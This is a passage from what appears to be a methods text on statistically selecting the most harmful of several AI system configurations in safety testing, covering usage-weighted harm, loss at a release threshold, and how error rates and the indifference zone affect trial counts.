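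Even a perfectly accurate score for each trial doesn't account for how many people use each system. Mythos may do more harm per task than Fable because its safeguards are looser, but far fewer people can use it. If Fable did a tenth of the harm per task but handled a hundred times as many tasks, it would do ten times as much harm in total. A tester who cares about total harm should multiply each system's mean harm per task by its expected number of tasks, and set δ as a difference in total harm.

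How much a wrong pick matters depends on where the systems are relative to T. If all five configurations are at least 30 points below T, it hardly matters whether the pick is 10 points less harmful than the worst. If the worst is just above T, the same mistake may lead to the release of a system that needed safeguards. The opposite error, in which U + δ is above T although every system is below it, leads to unnecessary safeguards or more testing. Chick and colleagues assume in their cost-based designs that the loss grows in proportion to the pick's shortfall, but here the loss jumps at T.

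A tester who cannot quantify the harm of missing a dangerous system can make that error rarer by lowering α and β. In Bechhofer's procedure, lowering α adds far fewer trials than reducing δ. For the 95% upper limit in the follow-up, cutting β from 5% to 1% doubles the number of trials. When the systems are close to T, it therefore makes sense to lower α and β first, and to reduce δ only as far as the headroom requires.
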